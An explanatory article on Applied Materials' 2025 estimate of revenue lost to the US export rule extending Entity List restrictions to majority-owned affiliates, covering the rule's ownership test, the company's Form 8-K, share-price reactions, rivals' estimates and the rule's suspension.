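# Applied Materials' 2025 disclosure of revenue losses from the US export rule on affiliates of listed companies

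## The export rule and how it reached Applied Materials' customers

On 2 October 2025 Applied Materials, a California company that makes machinery for chip factories, told investors that a three-day-old US export rule would cut its revenue by about $110 million in the quarter then ending and by about $600 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 October 2026. The rule extended the US government's restrictions on certain foreign companies to any foreign company that was at least half owned by them. The government suspended the rule after six weeks.

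Applied Materials' main product is wafer fab equipment, the machines that factories use to make chips on silicon wafers. A factory builds circuits layer by layer. It lays down thin films of material, etches patterns into them, implants ions to change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat and inspects the result, repeating the cycle many times before cutting the wafer into chips. Applied Materials sells machines for most of those steps. Factories tune each step to a particular machine, so they cannot easily switch suppliers, and they need replacement parts, software and visits from engineers for as long as the machines run. An export restriction on a factory therefore costs the supplier both new sales and income from equipment it installed years ago.

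The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of this machinery under the Export Administration Regulations, which it writes and enforces. Some controls depend on the item or the destination country, and others depend on the buyer. The best-known control based on the buyer is the Entity List. BIS describes it in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) as a list of foreign companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to which exporters may not send specified goods, software or technology without a license. The list began in 1997 as a measure against weapons of mass destruction, and BIS later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The Military End-User List is a separate, much shorter list of foreign military buyers, with its own license requirement for specified items.

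A license is BIS's permission for a particular export. Anyone may apply, but BIS generally presumes it will refuse, as it acknowledged in its press release on the new rule, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Exporters need a license to send some listed parties anything the regulations cover, including ordinary parts. For other listed parties, they need one only for items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods.

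### The position before 29 September 2025

Until the rule took effect, these restrictions generally applied only to the company BIS had named, under what BIS called the "legally distinct" standard. They covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones, unless BIS listed those too. An American toolmaker could therefore supply an unlisted chip factory whose controlling shareholder was on the Entity List, as long as no other control on the item, the country or the intended use prevented it.

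In its press release, BIS said the old lists had "completely excluded" companies that they did not name. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025) called that "highly misleading", with some justification. BIS had long warned exporters to take extra care with affiliates of listed companies, a subsidiary that bought goods as a front for its listed owner was probably already breaking the law, and the firm's own clients had faced investigations over such sales. Until the new rule, however, ownership alone did not trigger a license requirement if the exporter made its checks and found that the affiliate was a real, separate business.

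When BIS published the rule in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the main reason it gave was diversion. A listed company could set up a new company, buy goods through it and pass them along, and BIS would then have to find the new company and issue another rule to list it. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority vote of a committee drawn from several government departments, which is harder than filing the paperwork to form one. BIS was still listing companies by name in the month it published the rule. On 12 September 2025, it added 32 names to the list, including the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and its affiliates in China, Singapore and Taiwan (International Trade Insights, 2025).

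The other reason was consistency with the Treasury Department. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US financial sanctions, has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own 50% or more of it. BIS reasoned that exporters already checked ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule and could adapt those checks. It adopted the same threshold, called its version the Affiliates Rule, and asked for public comment on whether the threshold should be lower.

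### How the ownership test worked

Exporters had to count shares held by owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and some of the parties on the Treasury's main sanctions list, chiefly those under its Russia, Belarus and terrorism programs. They did not have to count shares held by companies on BIS's Unverified List, which covers buyers whose use of American goods the agency has been unable to check.

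The exporter then added the listed owners' stakes together, even if the owners were on different lists. If the total was 50% or more, the company was subject to the same restrictions as its owners, in any foreign country where it operated. If the owners' restrictions differed, the strictest applied, so, as Troutman Pepper Locke noted, a listed shareholder with a very small stake could determine the restrictions on a company mostly owned by a more lightly restricted shareholder.

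For example, the rule would cover a Chinese chip factory that is not itself on a list if listed company A owned 30% of it, listed company B owned 25%, and unlisted investors held the rest. Neither A nor B has a majority, but together they own 55%. If BIS required a license for every item sent to B and presumed refusal, but for A required one only for goods on the Commerce Control List and judged each case on its merits, B's stricter terms would apply to the factory, even though B is the smaller holder. A supplier would then need a license, which BIS would probably refuse, for each new machine and each spare part.

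Now B sells part of its stake to an unlisted investor and keeps 15%. The total falls to 30 + 15 = 45%, and the automatic license requirement disappears, for A's terms as well as B's, although nothing inside the factory has changed. The result would be the same if A had sold down to 15% instead, which would have left a total of 40%. But if B had sold the shares to a company in which A held a majority, they would still count, and the total would remain 55%.

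For indirect holdings, BIS applied the ownership test separately at each level rather than multiplying the percentages. Suppose that a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a chip factory. The holding company would meet the threshold and count as if it were listed itself, so the factory would meet the threshold too, even though the listed company's economic interest in it is only 25%. BIS worked through a chain of this kind in the Federal Register notice.

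The same method can exempt a factory in which a listed company has a larger interest. In *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), the law firm Davis Polk gave the example of a listed company that owns 40% of a factory directly and 49% of an intermediate company that owns the other 60%. The listed company's economic interest in the factory is about 69%. Under Treasury guidance the factory is still not restricted, because the listed company owns less than 50% of the intermediate company, so only its direct 40% stake in the factory counts. BIS's guidance did not expressly adopt this part of the Treasury's method. Davis Polk thought BIS would probably follow it, but an exporter that shipped on that basis would have been relying on a law firm's inference.

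The test applied only downward, from owners to the companies they owned. Thompson Hine, another law firm, noted in *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that a listed subsidiary did not bring its unlisted parent under the restrictions. The parent's other factories therefore stayed outside too, unless they had listed owners of their own. The rule also excluded companies incorporated in the United States.

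An equipment maker could still have been subject to the rule if it moved production overseas. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also controls goods made outside the United States for some listed buyers if American technology or software went into making them. The Affiliates Rule extended those controls to the buyers' affiliates, including affiliates with several owners, only one of which was such a buyer.

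### Warning signs, unknown owners and the temporary license

Exporters still had checks to make when a listed company owned less than 50% of a customer. BIS treated a significant minority stake, control without 50% ownership, or another close tie such as shared board members as a "red flag", its term for a sign that goods may be headed somewhere they should not go. For example, a listed company that held 45% of a factory and picked its managers did not bring the factory under the rule, but a supplier was supposed to satisfy itself that its machines would stay there.

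An exporter that knew, or had reason to know, that a customer had a listed owner had to find out the size of the owner's stake. If it could not, it had to apply for a license or use one of the few exceptions that applied. The application had to name the listed owners and explain how the exporter had tried to determine their stakes and why it had failed. Liability was strict, so an exporter unaware of a listed majority owner could still be in violation, though BIS would consider what the exporter knew when setting the penalty.

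Applying for a license was also a poor remedy in October 2025 because Congress had let government funding lapse. Davis Polk wrote on 6 October that the lapse had halted most of BIS's licensing work.

BIS eased the start of the rule in two ways. Goods already in transit on 29 September could still be delivered until 29 October. A temporary general license also allowed some sales without an application. It covered sales to affiliates in countries with close ties to the United States. It also covered sales to joint ventures in any country except Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, if the affiliate's listed owners shared the venture with an unlisted partner headquartered in the United States or one of those close countries. A chip factory in China could qualify for the license only as a joint venture of this kind, so a factory with purely Chinese shareholders could not use it.

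Published accounts disagree on when this temporary license was due to end. The text BIS added to the regulations set the date at 1 December 2025, but the summary in the same notice gave 28 November, which some law firms repeated. The discrepancy had no effect because BIS (2025) suspended the whole rule on 10 November, before either date.

A company covered by the rule could also request an exemption. It had to persuade the interagency committee that it posed no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner, and the committee could then add the exemption to the owner's entry on the list.

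### The dispute over the rule

The case for the rule is clear when the affiliate is a trading company with an office and a bank account. If the government has good reason to keep a technology from a company, that reason still applies when the company buys through a subsidiary. Without the rule, a listed company could evade the control by registering a new subsidiary. The rule fits chip factories less obviously, because companies don't build them to evade the list, and a large machine installed in a factory is harder to pass along than a box of components. But the owner shares in whatever the factory produces, so it benefits from the machine even if the machine never moves. That is a reasonable argument for covering factories, though it is broader than the diversion argument on which BIS chiefly relied.

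Exporters and their lawyers objected mostly to the burden of proof. Gibson Dunn, in *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), estimated that the rule brought thousands, and possibly tens of thousands, of additional companies under a license requirement. It named the remaining unlisted affiliates of the telecoms company Huawei that were majority-owned by listed parties, and numerous affiliates of the oil company CNOOC. The firm complained that BIS, which can draw on classified intelligence and embassy reports, had handed the job of tracing owners to companies that have neither. China's public company registry is fragmented and incomplete, and the commercial databases rely on the same filings. Chinese companies may also cite their country's data and counter-sanctions laws when they decline to answer an American supplier's questions. Foley Hoag, in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule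 and Compliance Implications* (2025), added that no service has full ownership data for private companies worldwide and that probably none ever will.

BIS was only partly right to answer that exporters already did this work for the Treasury. A firm with a good Treasury screening program had a head start, but it could not simply reuse the results. The US-China Business Council, which speaks for American companies that do business in China, pointed out in its comment to BIS (USCBC 2025) that the Treasury works from a single consolidated list and produces its own ownership intelligence, whereas the Affiliates Rule combined several lists with different terms. Foley Hoag noted that the Treasury adds together only the stakes of owners under the same kind of sanction, so a company can pass the Treasury's test and fail BIS's.

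Gibson Dunn put the number of affiliates covered by the rule in the tens of thousands, while BIS expected only about 245 extra license applications a year. Both figures could be roughly right. Many of the affiliates may never buy American goods that need a license, and a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the sale without applying. If suppliers do this, the number of applications is a poor guide to the rule's cost, most of which would be revenue that suppliers lose.

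Applied Materials was better placed than most exporters to cope with the paperwork. Gibson Dunn expected the heaviest burden to fall on distributors and high-volume sellers with thousands of buyers, and a lighter one on companies with specialized products and few customers. Applied Materials, which makes wafer fab equipment, fits the second group. Such a company can find out who owns the factories it supplies, or at least knows which ones to ask. It runs into difficulty when listed companies own 50% or more of a customer, because it has few other buyers for the same machines.

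## What the company disclosed and how large the sum was

Applied Materials published its two estimates in a Form 8-K, the report in which a US public company tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors about news between its quarterly reports. Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2025) is very short and contains only two paragraphs about the rule, legal wording and a signature.

The company wrote that it expected the rule to "further restrict" its ability to export certain products, and to provide certain parts and services, to "specific China-based customers" without a license. It estimated that it would lose about $110 million in revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 October, and about $600 million in fiscal 2026, without giving a range for either figure.

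The word "specific" suggests that the company had checked its customers' shareholders and listed the customers affected, rather than estimating the loss as a percentage of its sales in China. One word is weak evidence, but this reading fits a company with few customers, most of which it knows well.

Applied Materials also warned that the results could differ from its estimates, depending on how the government implemented and interpreted export regulations and license requirements. Companies attach such warnings to almost every forecast, and Applied Materials had used similar words in 2022 about a different set of controls. This warning had some substance, however, because BIS had not settled how exporters should count certain indirect shareholdings, and whether the rule covered a single large customer could have made a noticeable difference to the total.

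### What the company left out

Applied Materials did not name the customers or explain how it calculated its numbers. It also did not disclose some information an investor would need to use those numbers, including how much of the loss came from machines and how much from service, what it assumed about licenses, and how the lost sales would affect profit.

The split matters because lost service income recurs every year, unlike a lost machine sale. The division that sells chipmaking machines also had a higher operating margin in fiscal 2025, at 35.5% compared with 28.1% for the service division, according to Applied Materials' annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025).

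In August the company already had a large backlog of pending export license applications. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company's fourth-quarter forecast was based on BIS approving none of them in that period, which he called a conservative position. If the company still assumed this in October, the $110 million was the full value of the affected sales due that quarter. The $600 million is less clear, and could be either everything the company had hoped to sell to the affected customers in fiscal 2026 or what would be left after BIS had approved some of it.

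Applied Materials had disclosed more in October 2022, when the US government announced broad controls on chip technology for China. Its *Form 8-K* (2022) included a press release with a range around the estimated loss, new forecasts for total revenue and earnings per share, and a figure for inventory charges. The company also said it was applying for licenses. In 2025 it published none of this and did not formally change its August forecast for the quarter.

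### Why it "furnished" the report

The two estimates appear under Item 7.01 of the form, "Regulation FD Disclosure". Regulation FD (short for "fair disclosure") is an SEC rule that applies when a public company gives important unpublished information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it. The company must publish the same information at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the disclosure was unintentional.

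Applied Materials gave no reason for the disclosure, but it likely published the figure so that its staff could discuss it with investors. Once BIS had published the Affiliates Rule, investors had an obvious reason to ask a company with large sales in China how much revenue it would lose. Regulation FD did not require the company to announce a figure it had told nobody, but executives could not lawfully have given that figure to investors in a private call.

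Applied Materials stated that the report was furnished rather than "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 18 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it when they traded and it affected the price. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, but the defendant can avoid liability by proving that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was wrong. A company that furnishes information avoids liability under Section 18. It also keeps the information out of later offering documents that automatically incorporate its filed reports, where liability for errors is stricter.

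A furnished statement is still subject to the general prohibition on securities fraud, although an investor who sues under it must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Companies routinely furnish forecasts, and Applied Materials had used the same item and almost the same legal wording in October 2022, so the choice is not a sign that it doubted its estimates.

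### The sums against the company's revenue

Applied Materials (2025) reported fourth-quarter revenue of $6.80 billion. The $110 million in lost revenue was equal to about 1.6% of that. In August the company had forecast $6.7 billion, plus or minus $500 million, so the loss was a little over a fifth of the margin on either side. Revenue exceeded the midpoint of the forecast despite the loss.

The larger estimate, $600 million, was also small for a company of this size. It was 2.1% of fiscal 2025 revenue, which was $28.37 billion. The Korean news article *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (Kwon, 2026) reported fiscal 2026 revenue of $34.45 billion. The forecast loss was 1.7% of that total.

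The affected customers were all in China, so the forecast loss of $600 million is more usefully compared with the company's sales there. Applied Materials had $8.53 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, or 30% of its total, and the forecast loss was about 7% of that amount. This percentage understates the effect on sales to Chinese-owned factories. The company assigns revenue to the country where the customer's factory stands, so its China figure includes sales to plants owned by foreign chipmakers, which a rule aimed at affiliates of listed companies would normally not cover. The company does not publish a separate figure for Chinese-owned factories.

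Applied Materials' dependence on China had already been falling. China's share of total revenue peaked at 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, according to the company's *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and was 29% by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025. Over the full fiscal year, sales in China fell by $1.59 billion, more than two and a half times the loss the company forecast from the Affiliates Rule. Total revenue still rose 4%, because sales grew by 71% in Taiwan and 25% in Korea. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, China supplied 26% of revenue from chip equipment and services, which excludes equipment for making displays. The company said in its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected its Chinese revenue to grow in calendar 2026.

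The company gave no figure for lost profit, but one can be roughly estimated from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and delivering its products. That margin was 48.7% in fiscal 2025. If the lost sales would have earned the same margin, the rule would have cost the company about $290 million in gross profit in fiscal 2026, or 3.5% of the previous year's operating income of $8.29 billion. The true figure could have been higher. In 2022 the company expected the loss of Chinese business to lower its gross margin as well as its revenue, which suggests that those sales were more profitable than average or that some production costs remained after the sales were lost.

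### The weekly rates

The two estimates look inconsistent when set against the time they cover. The rule took effect on Monday 29 September, and the fiscal year ended on Sunday 26 October, exactly four weeks later. The weekly loss in each period was therefore:

- fiscal 2025: $110 million ÷ 4 weeks = $27.5 million a week
- fiscal 2026: $600 million ÷ 52 weeks = about $11.5 million a week

Applied Materials forecast a loss of $110 million in revenue for the four weeks in October and $600 million for fiscal 2026. At the October rate, a full year's loss would have been $1.43 billion, or about 17% of annual sales in China instead of 7%. At the fiscal 2026 rate, the four weeks in October would have cost only $46 million. The company did not explain the difference in the Form 8-K, so any explanation is an inference.

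The most likely explanation is that the company had an unusual number of deliveries due in those four weeks. Chipmaking machines are expensive, so a few shipments can account for much of a month's revenue. Applied Materials also warns in its annual report that supply disruptions can leave its results heavily dependent on deliveries at the end of a quarter, and these were the last four weeks of a quarter.

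Remarks by the chief financial officer, Brice Hill, on 13 November support this reading. According to AlphaStreet's *Applied Materials, Inc (AMAT) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he told an analyst that the machines behind the $110 million were already built (the company was by then free to ship them) and that it had not been building the rest. The $110 million estimate therefore seems to have been a count of finished machines with delivery dates. The $600 million estimate was a forecast of orders spread over a year. Hill's answer also suggests that most of the $110 million was equipment rather than service, but it gives little indication of the split within the $600 million.

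The export controls announced on 7 October 2022 cost the company about $280 million by the end of its fiscal year on 30 October, or more than $80 million a week. It expected to lose about $490 million in the following quarter, or roughly $38 million a week. The weekly rate fell by more than half, much as it did in the 2025 estimates.

The company may also have expected BIS to grant some licenses during fiscal 2026, or some customers to change their shareholders and escape the rule. It may have expected to sell those customers less even without the rule, which would have reduced the loss it attributed to the rule. In August it had said that Chinese chipmakers were slowing their spending after several periods of heavy investment.

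### Earlier losses from export controls

Applied Materials had published estimates of this kind at least twice before. The controls of October 2022 were by far the most expensive. They restricted advanced chipmaking in China as a whole, not only sales to listed companies, and the company first estimated a loss of $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, for the few weeks left in its fiscal year. The actual loss was $280 million, which was 30% below the central estimate but within the range. For fiscal 2023, the company forecast a loss of up to $2.5 billion, which it hoped to reduce to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. According to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), the reduction would depend partly on how quickly the government issued licenses and partly on how the affected customers redirected their investment.

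Applied Materials gave its next estimate after the US tightened the rules in December 2024 and January 2025. In its *Q1 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company forecast that it would lose about $400 million in revenue in fiscal 2025, and this time it specified that around half would be service revenue. Hill said service would account for more of the loss as the year went on because the company could no longer service certain customers.

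The table sets each full-year forecast against the company's revenue in the year before.

| Controls | Forecast loss of revenue | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Up to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2023; $1.5–2 billion after licenses and other mitigation | 9.7%; 5.8–7.8% after mitigation |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | About $400 million in fiscal 2025 | 1.5% |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | About $600 million in fiscal 2026 | 2.1% |

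The loss attributed to the Affiliates Rule was 50% larger than the estimate from earlier the same year and about a quarter of the gross figure for 2022. By this measure, the rule was a moderate addition to restrictions that had already caused most of the losses.

Hill also said that US export restrictions had together closed around 10% of China's market for chipmaking equipment to the company in fiscal 2024, and more than double that in fiscal 2025. Dickerson said the first 10% was mainly factories for the most advanced logic chips and Chinese producers of flash memory. He said the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 then closed off China's producers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, and some makers of less advanced chips, which took the total to "well over 20%". The Affiliates Rule could not have added much to that figure, because it applied for only four weeks of the fiscal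 year.

These percentages come from the company, whose executives cited them when analysts asked whether it was losing market share to competitors in China. Hill acknowledged that the company had lost share of the Chinese market as a whole, but said it was holding its share among the customers it could still supply. The company had an interest in drawing this distinction, because it attributes the decline to US export restrictions rather than to the company's products.

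The percentages also cover more than the dollar estimates, because they count everything the restricted factories spend on equipment, including what they would have spent with other suppliers. The dollar estimates count only revenue that Applied Materials had expected to receive. This may be why the forecast loss for fiscal 2025 was just $400 million even though the closed share of the market more than doubled that year. Chinese DRAM makers had bought heavily in 2024, and the company already expected some of those purchases not to recur. If the company calculated the $600 million in the same way, that figure was also a shortfall against its plans, not the full value of the business that the rule blocked.

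In February 2026 Applied Materials (2026) announced that it would pay the Commerce Department $252.5 million, its largest published payment over export controls, to settle BIS allegations that certain shipments to customers in China between November 2020 and July 2022 had broken the export regulations. The company attributed the shipments to its misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. The settlement was unrelated to the Affiliates Rule and was a cost for past sales, whereas the $110 million and $600 million were sales that the company expected to lose.

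## How investors and rival equipment makers responded

Applied Materials published its estimates after the stock market closed on Thursday 2 October 2025. Its shares had risen 2.69% that day to $223.59. They then fell by about 3% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026* (2025). The news site Parameter gave an after-hours price of $215.85, a drop of 3.46%. The table shows closing prices from MarketBeat's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2025).

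| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 26 September | $203.92 | +2.16% | Last close before the rule |
| Monday 29 September | $204.95 | +0.51% | Rule takes effect |
| Tuesday 30 September | $204.73 | −0.11% | |
| Wednesday 1 October | $217.74 | +6.35% | |
| Thursday 2 October | $223.59 | +2.69% | Company publishes its estimates after the close |
| Friday 3 October | $217.53 | −2.71% | First full day of trading after the estimates |
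| Monday 6 October | $223.91 | +2.93% | |

By Monday's close the shares were slightly above their price before the disclosure.

Thursday's rise was part of a wider rally. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, rose 1.9% to a record, according to Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2025). Bloomberg's *Tech Stock Buyers Emerge as Shutdown Extends* (2025) linked optimism about technology stocks to a share sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Applied Materials' shares had climbed about 40% since early September, so some holders may have been ready to sell on any bad news.

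### What the fall in the share price can show

Applied Materials had just under 800 million shares, so the after-hours drop of $7.74 a share took roughly $6 billion off its market value. The loss at Friday's close was $4.8 billion. Both sums are many times the $710 million of revenue that the company expected to lose. But a share price depends on profits over many years, so the better comparison is with the total profit lost, which depends on how long the losses last.

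If the loss is a one-off, $710 million of lost revenue would cost the company $213 million in operating profit, given its operating margin of about 30%. After tax at the 13% rate used in its forecasts, that is about $185 million, or 23 cents a share. The shares fell by $6.06 between Thursday's close and Friday's, about 26 times as much.

If the company permanently lost $600 million of revenue a year, its annual profit after tax would fall by about $157 million. The shares were trading at roughly 25 times earnings, defined here as fiscal 2025 operating income less 13% tax. At that multiple, the lost profit is worth about $3.9 billion, most of Friday's fall in market value. If the company could not cut operating costs as sales fell, the lost profit before tax would be closer to 48.7% of the lost revenue, the company's gross margin. The same calculation then gives more than $6 billion, about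 as much as the shares lost after hours.

If the estimates alone caused the fall, investors were treating the loss as lasting. But it is doubtful that the estimates were the only cause. Few people trade after hours, so a small number of orders can move the price. The rule had also been public for three days, during which the shares rose, so investors may already have allowed for some of the damage and reacted only to the part that surprised them. They may also have taken the disclosure as a sign that more restrictions would follow, which would lower the price for a reason not covered by the $600 million. The calculation also doesn't adjust for how other chip stocks moved on Friday.

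The multiple of 25 times earnings is also doubtful, because investors pay that much for a business they expect to grow, and equipment makers expected Chinese spending to decline.

Friday's 2.71% fall in the shares is weak evidence of what investors thought about the rule, mainly because moves of that size were common. The shares rose or fell by more on six of the next ten trading days, including a drop of 5.52% on 7 October.

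### Analysts' readings

Briefing.com's *Applied Materials warns of revenue hit from BIS affiliate rule* (2025), published on the Friday morning, called the loss modest and "manageable". Briefing.com expected demand for memory chips to outweigh the loss over the longer term, but it warned of more volatile quarterly results and thought it better to buy the shares after a dip than at their current high.

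Lam Research, a rival American equipment maker, told investors it estimated that every $100 billion of additional investment in data centers leads to about $8 billion of spending on wafer fab equipment. This helps to explain why AI mattered more to analysts. At that ratio, $7.5 billion of data-center investment would bring equipment makers a combined $600 million in sales, as much as Applied Materials expected to lose in a year. Applied Materials would get only part of that, but the technology companies were announcing projects many times larger than $7.5 billion.

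Analysts were still making a similar argument in November. Siddarth S and Chakravarty reported for Reuters that analysts expected weaker Chinese spending to do limited damage because the company already depended less on China. This suggests that the company could absorb the loss, but it is less reassuring about its Chinese business.

### What rivals told investors

Of the rivals, Lam gave the most specific estimate of the rule's effect. It competes with Applied Materials in machines that etch chips and deposit films on them. On 22 October its chief executive, Tim Archer, said that the rule would cut revenue by roughly $200 million in the December quarter and about $600 million in calendar 2026, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Lam's shares fell 2.53% after hours that day, although its results had beaten forecasts. Lam published its full results and a new forecast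 at the same time, so the fall is even weaker evidence of the rule's effect than the fall in Applied Materials' shares.

KLA, an American maker of machines that inspect and measure chips during production, expected to lose about $300–350 million through calendar 2026, according to Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* (2025). The company thought demand for advanced logic chips and DRAM would offset the loss.

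| Company | Date in 2025 | Forecast loss of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 2 October | $110 million | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2025, with the rule in force for four weeks |
| Applied Materials | 2 October | $600 million | Fiscal 2026, ending 25 October 2026 |
| Lam Research | 22 October | About $200 million | December quarter of 2025 |
| Lam Research | 22 October | About $600 million | Calendar 2026 |
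| KLA | End of October | $300–350 million | Through calendar 2026 |

The $600 million figures from Applied Materials and Lam cover different months. Applied Materials' fiscal 2026 included November and December 2025, which Lam counted in its $200 million, and ended about two months before Lam's calendar year. Lam was also the smaller company, so its $600 million was nearly 3% of a year's revenue at its current rate, compared with about 2% for Applied Materials.

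The companies' figures may also cover different things. Applied Materials included parts and services, while Archer referred to "shipments" to certain Chinese customers without saying whether his figure included service. Briefing.com attributed KLA's loss to export controls in general. Each company measured the loss against its own sales plans, so one that had already stopped expecting orders from a customer would report a smaller loss than one that still expected them.

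Lam expected China to provide less than 30% of its revenue in 2026, down from 43% in the September quarter. The rule can explain only a small part of that drop. Archer also cited strong growth in worldwide equipment spending, which would reduce China's share even if sales there held steady, and he expected Chinese chipmakers to invest less.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, gave no estimate of the rule's effect and did not mention the rule on its call of 15 October (ASML, 2025). It expected its Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 because it considered recent sales far above a normal level, as it had been working through a backlog of Chinese orders it had earlier been unable to fill. An analyst from the bank Berenberg questioned this forecast because she saw no sign of the Chinese market weakening further. ASML's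 finance chief, Roger Dassen, conceded that Chinese sales had already surprised the company that year.

Another Dutch company, ASM International, did report an effect. It competes directly with Applied Materials in machines that deposit very thin films. In *ASM reports third quarter 2025 results* (2025), published on 28 October, the company said that orders from China had dropped substantially, partly because of "recently announced export restrictions", but it did not name the restrictions or say how much of the drop they caused. The quarter ended on 30 September, the second day of the Affiliates Rule, so the rule could have affected those orders only if ASM had removed or held back some of them at the last moment. BIS had also added Chinese companies to the Entity List by name earlier in September.

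ASM had expected fourth-quarter orders slightly above the third quarter's €637 million but received about €800 million, according to ASM International's *ASM pre-announces Q4 bookings and revenue ahead of expectations* (2026). It attributed the difference to strong demand for advanced logic chips and a rebound in Chinese orders toward the end of the quarter. BIS had suspended the rule on 10 November, so the timing of the rebound fits a release of blocked orders, although ASM did not give that explanation.

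### The complaint about foreign competitors

On 13 November Dickerson, Applied Materials' chief executive, complained that equipment companies outside the United States "don't have the same restrictions". He said restricted Chinese customers could therefore buy from those companies "even if they would rather buy from Applied", according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call. He did not name any suppliers or give a figure for the lost sales. BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule by then, so he was mainly describing customers that Applied Materials had lost under older controls, especially China's DRAM makers.

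His complaint is well supported for those older controls. Van Gerven (2024) reported in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that when the US tightened its rules in December 2024, ASML and ASM were exempt unless the Dutch government adopted the same measures. ASML had benefited from a similar gap after the controls of October 2022. Dassen said then that the direct effect on ASML was "fairly limited" because it was a European company with little US technology in its machines, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Sees 'Fairly Limited' Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022).

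ASML's sales figures help Dickerson less than they first appear to. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. But that quarter ended before the Affiliates Rule took effect, and Applied Materials does not make lithography machines, so ASML was not taking its orders. Chinese factories were also buying more from American suppliers. China supplied 43% of Lam's revenue that quarter, up from 35% in the previous one, and 39% of KLA's.

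Dutch companies also faced export controls. Under US pressure, the Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and from September 2023 it required licenses for many of the next most advanced. The United States controlled exports of two older ASML models until the Dutch took over that licensing in September 2024, according to teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Dutch controls depended on the model of machine and had no equivalent of the 50% ownership test. A Chinese factory that fell under the Affiliates Rule because of its shareholders could still buy any Dutch machine outside those controls, unless US law also covered the sale.

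The Affiliates Rule sometimes covered sales by foreign equipment makers, because it extended the foreign direct product rules. But an affiliate took on the same restrictions as its owner, so a Dutch supplier that was exempt when selling to the owner was presumably also exempt when selling to the affiliate. Foreign companies with factories in the United States were more exposed, because US export rules apply to anything shipped from the country. ASM has American facilities, which may be one reason it reported an effect and ASML did not.

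The Affiliates Rule thus probably gave foreign suppliers an advantage, but a smaller one than Dickerson's remark implied. Six weeks was also very little time for a factory to switch to another supplier's machines, and none of the companies reported winning an order because of the rule.

Foreign competition also cannot explain why Applied Materials did worse in China than its American peers. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, said on the November call that Chinese revenue had probably risen by about 20% that year at the company's closest US rival, presumably Lam, and had probably fallen by more than 10% at Applied Materials. Both companies were subject to US controls. Analysts at Jefferies, quoted by Siddarth S and Chakravarty, called the possible loss of market share "the big debate".

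Dickerson and Hill, the finance chief, blamed the difference on the mix of customers. Applied Materials had been strong in DRAM, where the US had closed off the Chinese producers, and weak in flash memory, where they presumed that foreign-owned factories in China had been buying heavily. The DRAM explanation is plausible, but the flash explanation fits poorly with Lam's account three weeks earlier. Lam had said that in its September quarter, sales to foreign-owned factories in China were steady and the growth came from Chinese companies.

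## The suspension and what became of the forecast loss

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many other components. These greatly expanded the controls China had introduced on some rare earths in April, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). From 1 December, foreign companies would need Chinese permission to sell certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ministry also adopted its own 50% ownership test for affiliates of buyers on its restricted lists. It planned to review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or the machines that make them.

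The US rule kept Applied Materials from selling to some customers in China, and China's export controls could have made it harder for the company to build machines for customers anywhere. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the company warned that some of its products used rare earths that China had put under export control that year, and that more controls might follow.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in return for China suspending its new rare-earth controls. A White House fact sheet of 1 November gave 10 November as the starting date. The rule stayed in force until then, so suppliers still needed licenses.

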